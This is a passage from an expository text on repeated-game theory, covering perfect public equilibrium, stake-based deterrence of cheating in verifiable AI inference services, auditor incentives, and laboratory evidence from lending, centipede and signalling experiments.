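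Subgame perfection is little help in checking such arrangements, because the partners' choices are hidden. Game theorists use perfect public equilibrium instead. A public strategy depends only on the public history *h*, meaning what everyone has seen so far. Public strategies $s^*$ form a perfect public equilibrium if, for every party $i$, every public history $h$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$,

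$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^* \mid h) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^* \mid h),$$

where $u_i(\cdot \mid h)$ is the expected discounted payoff from that point on.

The definition does not include beliefs. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) explains that a player may not know which point in the tree play has reached, but the other players will behave the same way at every point it could be, because they ignore their own private information. A belief about what they privately know would not change the player's best response.

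Perfect public equilibria are sequential equilibria, but some sequential equilibria are not public. If the players do not randomise, every sequential equilibrium has the same outcome as some perfect public equilibrium. If they do randomise, each player's own past actions can help it guess what the others did. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can sometimes make better use of information by taking their own past actions into account. Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, give cases in which a less informative public signal allows outcomes that are better for everyone.

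### When each party holds its own evidence

Beliefs matter again when the parties see different things. In *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori attributes the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information.

*Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the problem with a two-period example. In the first period, the partners work or shirk as before. In the second, each chooses "good" or "bad", and they get 3 each if both choose good, 1 each if both choose bad, and 0 each if their choices differ. Suppose each partner privately receives a signal about the other's effort that is correct 99% of the time, with independent errors. Both plan to work, then choose good after a good signal and bad after a bad one.

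A partner who receives a bad signal must conclude that it is an error, because under the plan the other partner worked. The other partner has very probably received a good signal and will choose good, so choosing good is worth 2.97 and carrying out the punishment is worth 0.01. Neither partner would punish, so each gains 1 by shirking in the first period. If the signal were public, each would know that the other had seen it, and the punishment would work.

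One way around this is a belief-free equilibrium, in which players randomize, with probabilities that depend on their signals, so that the others are indifferent between their actions whatever anyone has seen. Wolitzky doubts that this is realistic, since a player with even a small private reason to prefer one action would choose it. Players can also announce their signals publicly, which a shared ledger helps them do, but they still need a reason to be truthful.

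Private evidence also produces empty threats. Suppose members of a large group trade in random, anonymous pairs, and each cooperates until someone cheats them, then cheats everybody forever. If one member cheats, the cheating spreads and eventually reaches that member, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium if the members are patient. But a patient first victim may prefer to keep cooperating, because joining in would spread the cheating faster. The strategies are therefore not a sequential equilibrium. In 1994 Glenn Ellison fixed this by making the punishment mild enough that a victim is willing to carry it out. Even then, a few members who always cheat are a serious problem for an anonymous group, so trading platforms keep records of past behaviour.

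### A deposit that shrinks

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies slow cheating in paid AI inference, where a provider runs a trained model to answer customers' requests. The provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model. As with the two clouds, cryptographic proofs take too much computation, so some services rely on deposits. The provider pledges a stake, often coins that already serve as a deposit on the Ethereum blockchain, and the service reruns some requests to check the answers.

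In each round, the provider earns *r* and can save Δ by cheating. An audit takes place with probability *c* and always detects cheating, in which case the provider loses a fraction α of its current stake *S*. It keeps its pay either way. The usual test is that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the saving:

$$c\alpha S \ge \Delta.$$

With *c* = 0.01, α = 0.2 and Δ = 1, the provider needs a stake of 500. But the first penalty reduces the stake to 400, which lowers the expected penalty to 0.8. The saving from cheating is still 1, so a provider that an audit has caught once gains by cheating again.

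To find the stake that prevents this, suppose the provider always cheats. Each round reduces its stake by a fraction *c*α on average, so after *t* rounds its expected stake is $S_0(1 - c\alpha)^t$. The total discounted gain over honesty is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t\left[\Delta - c\alpha S_0(1-c\alpha)^t\right] = \frac{\Delta}{1-\delta} - \frac{c\alpha S_0}{1-\delta(1-c\alpha)}.$$

This is zero or less only if

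$$\frac{c\alpha S_0}{\Delta} \;\ge\; 1 + c\alpha\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With δ = 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.038, so the required stake rises from 500 to 519. Multiplying both sides by Δ/(*c*α) shows where the extra 19 comes from:

$$S_0 \ge \frac{\Delta}{c\alpha} + \frac{\delta\Delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The first term is the one-round requirement, and the second is the present value of all future savings. Partial penalties can never total more than the original stake, so the stake has to cover the gains from cheating over the whole relationship.

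A stake of 519 makes honesty the best plan at the start, but not after every history. A provider that had cheated and lost a fifth of its stake would have 415 left and would do best to go on cheating. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfect. Shang and colleagues show that expelling providers whose stake falls to between 1 and 10 per cent of its starting value hardly helps, because a stake takes at least nine penalties to fall that far. In their model, a minimum stake of 500 would solve this, whether the service expelled providers that fell below it or made them top up. The expected penalty would then cover the saving from cheating at every permitted stake.

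### How large is the gap in practice?

Shang and colleagues apply their formula to three services at δ = 0.95. They report that constant cheating would raise a provider's profit by 5.4 to 8.2 per cent at EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9 per cent at VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5 per cent at Sertn, although all three pass the one-round test.

These percentages look too high for the inputs. The formula assumes a stake just large enough to pass the one-round test, and Shang and colleagues put the saving at 15 to 40 per cent of the reward. With *c* = 0.01 and α = 0.2, their figures for an EigenAI-like design, the extra profit is about 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. They also report actual stakes of 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward. If the saving is a quarter of the reward, their repeated-game condition requires a stake of only 130 times the reward, so a provider with the stakes they report would have no reason to cheat.

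Other assumptions understate the gap. Shang and colleagues use values of δ from 0.92 to 0.98, but the departure rates they cite, 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of providers a day, imply values of about 0.985 to 0.995. These would raise the required stake in the example from 519 to roughly 565 to 695. Shang and colleagues also treat a day as one round. A provider that handled 1,000 requests a day, each with its own audit and penalty, would save far more before leaving. With δ still at 0.95 per day, the condition would require a stake of about 5,000 times the reward for one request, which many providers in the reported range would not have. Whether these services are safe therefore depends mainly on how many requests a provider handles under one stake.

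### Taking the whole deposit

The gap disappears if a provider caught cheating loses its whole stake and has to leave. With α = 1 and *c* = 0.01, a stake of 100 passes the one-round test. A provider that cheats until an audit catches it then earns 16.8*r* on average, compared with 20*r* for honesty, because it loses its future business along with its stake.

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results back to it, requires anyone who reports a result to put up a bond of 3,600 ether, according to its *BoLD FAQ*. Others can challenge the report, and the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of computation, which Ethereum checks. The losing side forfeits its entire bond and the honest side gets its money back. Every new false report requires a new bond, so the penalty does not shrink with repetition. The defenders receive only 1 per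 cent of the confiscated money, because a larger reward could let an attacker recover its losses by also posting the honest bond.

Honest parties still have to get their replies onto Ethereum in time. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that they need at most about 60 transactions during a challenge period of roughly 50,000 blocks.

Full confiscation suits Arbitrum because its computations always give the same result, so an honest party always wins. But two honest runs of a language model can differ slightly on different hardware. If an audit flags such a difference as cheating, full confiscation ruins an honest provider. *EigenAI* (2026) tries to remove the differences by fixing the model, hardware, software versions and random seed for every request, so that anyone can repeat the run exactly.

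*On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) proposes partial penalties for another reason. It would take only enough stake from a group of attackers to leave them too small to attack again. If an attack needs a third of the total stake and the attackers hold 40 per cent, each loses one sixth. The penalty does not depend on what the attackers gained, so it does not by itself make a first attempt unprofitable.

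Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market for AI inference in which the deposit grows with work. The market holds back each payment for several days, and a worker that it catches cheating loses everything still pending. Cheating on a job brings a gain *g*. If *p* is the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that the audit detects cheating, *B* any initial bond and *E* the pending earnings, cheating never pays as long as

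$$p\,d\,(B + E) \ge g$$

holds for every job. The one-job test is enough here because detection ends the relationship, so a worker's expected gain is a sum of terms that are all zero or negative. With a seven-day delay and a detection rate of 90 per cent, about one audit every three days per worker is enough, however many jobs the worker does.

The scheme works only if audits rarely lead to false accusations. If workers will accept losing at most 1 per cent of their income to false accusations, and cheating could save them as much as the whole payment for a job, the false accusation rate must be below 0.9 per cent. Above that rate, any audit frequency high enough to deter cheating drives honest workers away. A longer delay does not help, because it increases the loss from a false accusation as much as the penalty for cheating.

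### Penalties that depend on the record

Shang and colleagues keep partial penalties but make them depend on the provider's history. Their mechanism has three parts.

1. The service keeps a suspicion score based on signs such as unusual outputs, response times or disagreement with other providers. Audits become more frequent as the score rises.
2. The service estimates the probability that the provider is a cheat. Clean audits lower the estimate and a detected cheat raises it to 1. The penalty rises with the estimate, from about 20 to 50 per cent of the stake in their suggested settings.
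3. After a provider asks to withdraw its stake, the service can still confiscate a gradually shrinking part of it for 200 days.

With these settings and the warning signs Shang and colleagues assumed, a provider that always cheated would face audits in about 23 per cent of rounds instead of 1 per cent. It would lose almost 12 per cent of its remaining stake per round on average, instead of 0.2 per cent. In tests with nine pairs of language models, the warning signs were stronger than assumed.

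Simulations compared the mechanism with two simpler designs. All three started by auditing 20 per cent of rounds, but the new mechanism started with a penalty of only 10 per cent, to test its parts that respond to history. The table gives the extra profit from cheating.

| Provider's strategy | Fixed penalty of 50% | Fixed penalty of 40% | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats in half of all rounds | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
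| Cheats at the most profitable constant rate | 9.4% | 13.6% | 6.2% |
| Cheats periodically | 10.3% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Cheats, then leaves | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.3% |

The mechanism reduced the profit from the more damaging strategies by 31 to 54 per cent compared with the weaker of the simple designs, but cheating was still profitable. With a starting penalty of 20 per cent, cheating and then leaving was no longer profitable on average, but the best constant rate of cheating still earned 2.9 per cent. At 30 per cent, neither strategy was profitable. Under full confiscation, every strategy tested lost more than 80 per cent.

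Shang and colleagues' theorem covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate, so it does not rule out a provider that times its cheating to keep its suspicion score low. They leave open whether the guarantee extends to such strategies.

### Only one party makes choices

The provider is the only strategic party in this model. The service commits to its audit rules, and the auditors always do their job. Nobody's hidden moves matter to the provider, so the equilibrium is just the provider's best plan, and beliefs about other players have no role.

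Real auditors have interests too, and because most answers are correct, they can save effort by approving answers unchecked. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reduce this temptation by making a check take only about 1 per cent of the work of producing the answer, and by requiring auditors to submit samples from their own calculations. Auditors commit to their results before seeing anyone else's, so they cannot copy. A disputed verdict can go once to a newly drawn group. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes honest voting the only Nash equilibrium, but they assume that most auditors in the whole network are honest.

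An auditor whose run disagrees with the provider's also holds private evidence, since the provider may have cheated or the two machines may have rounded numbers differently. If the service punishes auditors who disagree with the majority, the auditor's best report depends on what it thinks the others saw, as in the two-period partnership. Shang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that at least one auditor in each group is honest.

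The service may not want to keep auditing either. If every provider is honest, audits cost money and find nothing, so a service that can skip them unnoticed is tempted to do so, like the camera buyer who has to pay for testing. Shang and colleagues calculate the cheapest audit rule that deters cheating, but assume the service follows it. In Lin and Zhang's market, a public random number published after the worker has delivered determines which jobs the service must audit, so anyone can check that it selected the right ones.

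## Do people behave as sequential equilibrium predicts?

An equilibrium proof predicts what parties will do only if they reason roughly as the theory assumes. Since the 1980s, economists have tested this assumption by paying volunteers to play games with known sequential equilibria. The volunteers cared about their reputations, as the theory predicts, but usually cooperated longer than it allows.

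### A lending game

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had one borrower face eight lenders in turn. Each lender decided whether to lend, knowing how the borrower had treated the earlier lenders. A borrower who got a loan then repaid it or defaulted. The payoffs below come from Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, and are in a laboratory currency that players exchanged for dollars.

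| Outcome | Lender's payoff | Ordinary borrower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Loan not repaid | −100 | 150 |

Some borrowers had payoffs that made repaying the better choice. Lenders knew that a third of borrowers in these sessions were reliable in this sense, but not whether they were facing one. If no borrowers were reliable, the last lender would refuse, so the borrower would have no reason to repay in the round before, and by backward induction nobody would ever lend. When some are reliable, the others can gain by imitating them.

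A lender breaks even on a loan if the chance of repayment is 11/14, or 79 per cent. Ordinary borrowers default in the last round, so the last lender must be 79 per cent sure that the borrower is reliable. By backward induction, a lender with *n* rounds left, including the current one, needs to be only $(11/14)^n$ sure. This threshold is 30 per cent in round four of eight and 38 per cent in round five.

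Lenders who start at one in three should therefore always lend in the first four rounds, and ordinary borrowers should always repay in the first three. In rounds four to eight, ordinary borrowers should default with probabilities of about 19, 35, 42, 56 and 100 per cent. Each repayment then improves their reputation just enough to keep the next lender undecided. From round five, lenders should lend to a borrower with a clean record 64 per cent of the time. They should never lend after a default.

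Each session repeated the eight-round game roughly 70 to 100 times, and with experience, play came to resemble the equilibrium. Defaults became more common towards the end of each game, and lending rates often matched the prediction. But ordinary borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted, and lenders occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted.

Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment with a "homemade prior", a belief that players bring to the laboratory. If lenders think that 17 per cent of ordinary borrowers will behave like reliable ones, the borrower's starting reputation rises from 33 to about 45 per cent, and the first defaults move from round four to round five. The same figure fitted sessions in which a tenth of the borrowers were reliable. They then ran sessions with no reliable borrowers, where the equilibrium without a homemade prior predicts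 no lending. Lenders lent anyway, and a prior of about 17 per cent again fitted best.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because each estimate used only the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. Schmidt refitted the model to all the rounds and found priors of 20 per cent when no borrowers were reliable, 19 per cent when a tenth were and 7 per cent when a third were. Two sessions with identical rules gave priors of 55 and 19 per cent. The reputation model still did much better than a simple alternative in which players ignored the past and chose with fixed probabilities. A homemade prior therefore helps to describe how a group has played, but a designer cannot use it to predict how the next group will play.

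### When the payoffs change

In 1992, Neral and Ochs ran a six-round version in which the borrower faced the same lender throughout. According to Schmidt, they first used Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs and then reduced the ordinary borrower's payoff from defaulting. In the equilibrium, lenders lend just often enough to leave the borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. If a default paid 100 instead of 150, for example, lenders would lend 44 per cent of the time instead of 64. Borrowers would not change their behaviour, because their default rate depends only on the lender's payoffs.

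Both predictions failed, and no homemade prior can explain why. Schmidt's estimate of the prior is 6 per cent with the original payoffs and 30 per cent with the reduced ones, which suggests that people repaid for longer when defaulting paid less. This matters for the camera sale with costly testing, where in theory a larger deposit would not make the seller cheat less often, but real sellers might well respond to it.

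In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested a repeated version of the market game, in which a monopolist faced eight entrants in turn. In any single round, weak monopolists earned more by sharing the market and strong ones by fighting. If all monopolists are weak, sequential equilibrium predicts that every entrant enters and no monopolist fights. Yet weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong ones. Jung and colleagues rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model and found that more general sequential equilibrium models failed too. Homemade priors did not explain these failures.

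By contrast, *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) found strong support for the sequential equilibrium prediction when it varied players' ability to build a reputation and their beliefs about whether their opponent was altruistic. But *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* found that people with a reputation to defend faced more challenges from a single long-term opponent than from a series of short-term ones, which the theory rules out. These people behaved more predictably than the equilibrium requires, so challenging them revealed information that only a long-term opponent could use later.

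### A growing pile of money

Backward induction does worse in the centipede game, which *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) used to test it. Two players take turns, starting with one pot of 40 cents and another of 10 cents. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pot to the other player, or pass, which doubles both pots. After four passes the game ends, and the first player gets $6.40 and the second $1.60.

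At the last decision, the second player does better by taking 3.20 than by passing for 1.60. The first player should therefore take at the third decision, the second player at the second, and the first player at the first. Nash, subgame perfect and sequential equilibrium all predict this outcome.

The table shows what happened in 281 games, using counts from McKelvey and Palfrey (2015), an erratum to a later paper. The last column gives what a player would have earned on average by passing and then taking at the next opportunity, given how the opponents actually played.

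| Decision | Games that reached it | Players who took | Payoff from taking | Average payoff from passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first player) | 281 | 7% | $0.40 | $1.06 |
| 2 (second player) | 261 | 38% | $0.80 | $1.40 |
| 3 (first player) | 161 | 64% | $1.60 | $2.18 |
| 4 (second player) | 57 | 75% | $3.20 | $1.60 |

Anyone who followed the equilibrium would have earned less than by passing. At each of the first three decisions, passing halves a player's money if the opponent then takes, and quadruples it if the opponent passes. Passing therefore earns more on average than taking if the opponent passes more than one time in seven, and opponents did so at every stage.

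In a version with six decisions, only two of 281 first players took on their first move. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, only one of the 138 students took at every opportunity. One student left with 75 dollars, while equilibrium play would have earned 7 dollars, including a 3-dollar fee for turning up.

McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the results by suggesting that players thought a few of their opponents might be altruists, who pass because it increases the total. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early on and take later, much as ordinary borrowers repay early loans. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* tested this explanation with a game in which the two pots start equal and each pass only moves money from one to the other. An altruist has no reason to pass here, but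 over half of the games went beyond the first move.

Players learned from experience, and later games in a session tended to end sooner, but play did not reach the equilibrium. In *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form* (Nagel and Tang, 1998), subjects played 100 times against randomly chosen opponents, and EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that the results were similar.

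### Beliefs about messages that nobody sends

The lending and centipede games test whether people reason backwards, while signalling games can test what they believe about moves that an equilibrium rules out. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt (1993) used one type of game with two Nash equilibria, only one of them sequential, and another with two sequential equilibria, only one of which passes a test like the intuitive criterion. They varied the payoffs without changing which equilibria existed. With some payoffs, players more often reached the equilibrium that passes the stricter test, and with others, the one that fails it.

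The difference came from what players learned before their behaviour settled. In the changed trading game, where a buyer loses 1 by paying for a faulty item, inexperienced sellers might ship mostly faulty items, so buyers would learn to block payments and sellers would stop shipping. The buyers would then remain suspicious because no new parcels would arrive to change their minds. If the early parcels were mostly good, the same buyers and sellers could end up trading. Off-path beliefs in these experiments therefore came from memories of early play, which neither trembles nor forward induction describes.

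Brandts and Holt confirmed this idea experimentally. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* found that the idea predicts which way players will switch strategies but not how fast, and that a more general learning model predicts the speed better. Banks, Camerer and Porter found more support for refinements in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*. Their subjects tended to choose the more refined equilibrium, up to divinity, which is stricter than the intuitive criterion. But one game did not fit the pattern, so they concluded that outcomes depend on the game.

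*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* reports less favourable evidence from a simulated market in which firms could spend money to signal their value to investors. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often failed to predict the outcome when another sequential equilibrium made some players better off and none worse off. Investors based their bids mainly on what firms' earlier signals had turned out to mean.

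### Errors that depend on what they cost

One explanation for these failures is that people make mistakes, expect others to make them, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, turned this into a notion of equilibrium. In its most common form, a player at an information set chooses action *a* with probability

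$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}},$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected payoff from *a* when everyone, including the player later on, makes errors of this kind. The number λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. If λ is 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best action.

The errors resemble the trembles in the definition of sequential equilibrium but do not shrink to zero, so Bayes' rule determines every belief. As λ grows, the solution usually leads to a single sequential equilibrium.

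For the four-decision centipede game, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ at 1.70 per dollar. At the last decision, taking is worth 1.60 more than passing, so the predicted odds of taking are $e^{2.72}$, or about 15 to 1. Because the second player occasionally passes there, the first player has a small chance of receiving 6.40 by passing at the third decision, which makes passing worth about 1.15 on average. Taking is worth 1.60, so the first player is predicted to take 68 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation for the two earlier decisions gives the following predictions.

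| Decision | Predicted to take | Actually took |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 68% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 75% |

The model explains why players pass at the start without assuming that anyone is altruistic. But it overestimates how many players take at the first decision, especially in the six-decision game, where it predicts 24 per cent and fewer than 1 per cent did. The estimate of λ is also much lower for that game, at 0.61. If λ changes this much between two versions of one game, an analyst can't apply a laboratory estimate of it to a protocol.

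Schmidt used the lending data to test a simpler model of errors, in which players expect a fixed share of all actions to be accidents. In this model, a single default need not ruin a borrower's reputation. With the parameter values that best fit the sessions where a third of borrowers were reliable, a default in the first round lowers the borrower's reputation from 44 to 26 per cent, and the next lender still intends to lend 29 per cent of the time. This helps explain why lenders sometimes forgave a default. But statistical tests rejected this model in 11 of 15 sessions, compared with 4 for the model with homemade priors.

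Errors matter most where a protocol relies on a tie, as the camera sale does when testing is free. With λ at 1.70 per dollar, the buyer would test only about two-thirds of the time, and the seller would ship the faulty camera about once in 1,100 sales. If the players were less sensitive to payoffs, the seller would cheat more often.

### Beliefs that experience never corrects

Players can also fail to reach a Nash equilibrium without making any errors, because they never find out what would happen off-path. Fudenberg and Levine described this situation in 1993 as a self-confirming equilibrium. Let $\hat{s}_{-i}$ be what party $i$ believes the others will do. Strategies $s^*$ are a self-confirming equilibrium if, for every party $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$,

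$$u_i(s_i^*, \hat{s}_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(s_i, \hat{s}_{-i}),$$

and each party's beliefs match the others' actual behaviour at every information set that play reaches. In a Nash equilibrium the beliefs must be right everywhere.

The difference matters when several parties hold conflicting beliefs. Suppose a buyer and a seller can each start a groundless dispute, gaining 3 if the arbiter rules in their favour and losing 1 otherwise. The arbiter cannot tell who started it. Each party holds back only if it thinks its chance of winning is at most one in four. The two chances add up to one, so in a Nash equilibrium at least one party would start a dispute. But if both think their own chance is that low, neither starts a dispute, so neither discovers its mistake.

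In the file-storage protocol without a reward for complaining, an operator might likewise store files honestly because it wrongly believes that clients would complain. Such a mistaken fear of punishment can last indefinitely, but the protocol stops working once an operator deletes a file and gets away with it. In the repaired protocol, an operator that wrongly believes nobody will complain deletes a file, loses its deposit and learns the truth, so this kind of mistake tends to correct itself.

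Self-confirming equilibrium fits the signalling experiments, where early experience left players with lasting beliefs about unused messages. It does not explain the centipede game, where a quarter of the players who reached the last decision passed and gave up $1.60. No belief about the opponent could justify passing, since the opponent had no more moves.

### What carries over to protocols

Many parties to real protocols are companies or programs, with more money at stake than the students had and more time to calculate. Higher stakes seem to bring play a little closer to the equilibrium prediction. EconPort reports that 15 per cent of first players ended a high-payoff centipede game on their first move, compared with 7 per cent in the ordinary game. Experience has a larger effect. In Schmidt's estimates for the lending sessions where a third of borrowers were reliable, the share of choices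 that looked random fell from 30 per cent in the first third of the games to 12 per cent in the last third.

It is less clear whether skill at thinking ahead makes people follow the equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2009 that chess grandmasters always took at the first decision of the centipede game when they played one another, but a later experiment with strong chess players did not reproduce this. A skilled player who expects others to pass should pass too.

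Software doesn't mistype or act out of generosity, but it can have bugs. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players' errors are independent, while parties running the same program will all make the same error at once. A protocol that tolerates occasional individual errors may therefore fail if a widely used program has a bug.

The laboratory results also cast doubt on protections that rely on long chains of backward induction. A client could announce exactly how many jobs it will give Dong and colleagues' two clouds, so that backward induction from the last job should rule out collusion. But suppose one cloud thinks there is a 17 per cent chance that the other will keep colluding until someone betrays it, and otherwise expects it to be honest. Colluding until the last job loses 65 immediately if the other cloud is honest, but earns an extra 10 on most jobs if the other is loyal. With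 33 or more jobs left, colluding gives a higher average payoff than being honest from the start. Nobody knows how likely cloud companies think such loyalty is, and the 17 per cent figure comes from students playing for small sums.

The designer can rely less on such guesses by making dishonesty more costly. If the Prisoner's contract required a deposit of 160 instead of 60, trying to collude with an honest cloud would cost 165 instead of 65. By the same calculation, a cloud would then need at least 82 jobs, rather than 33, before colluding became worthwhile.
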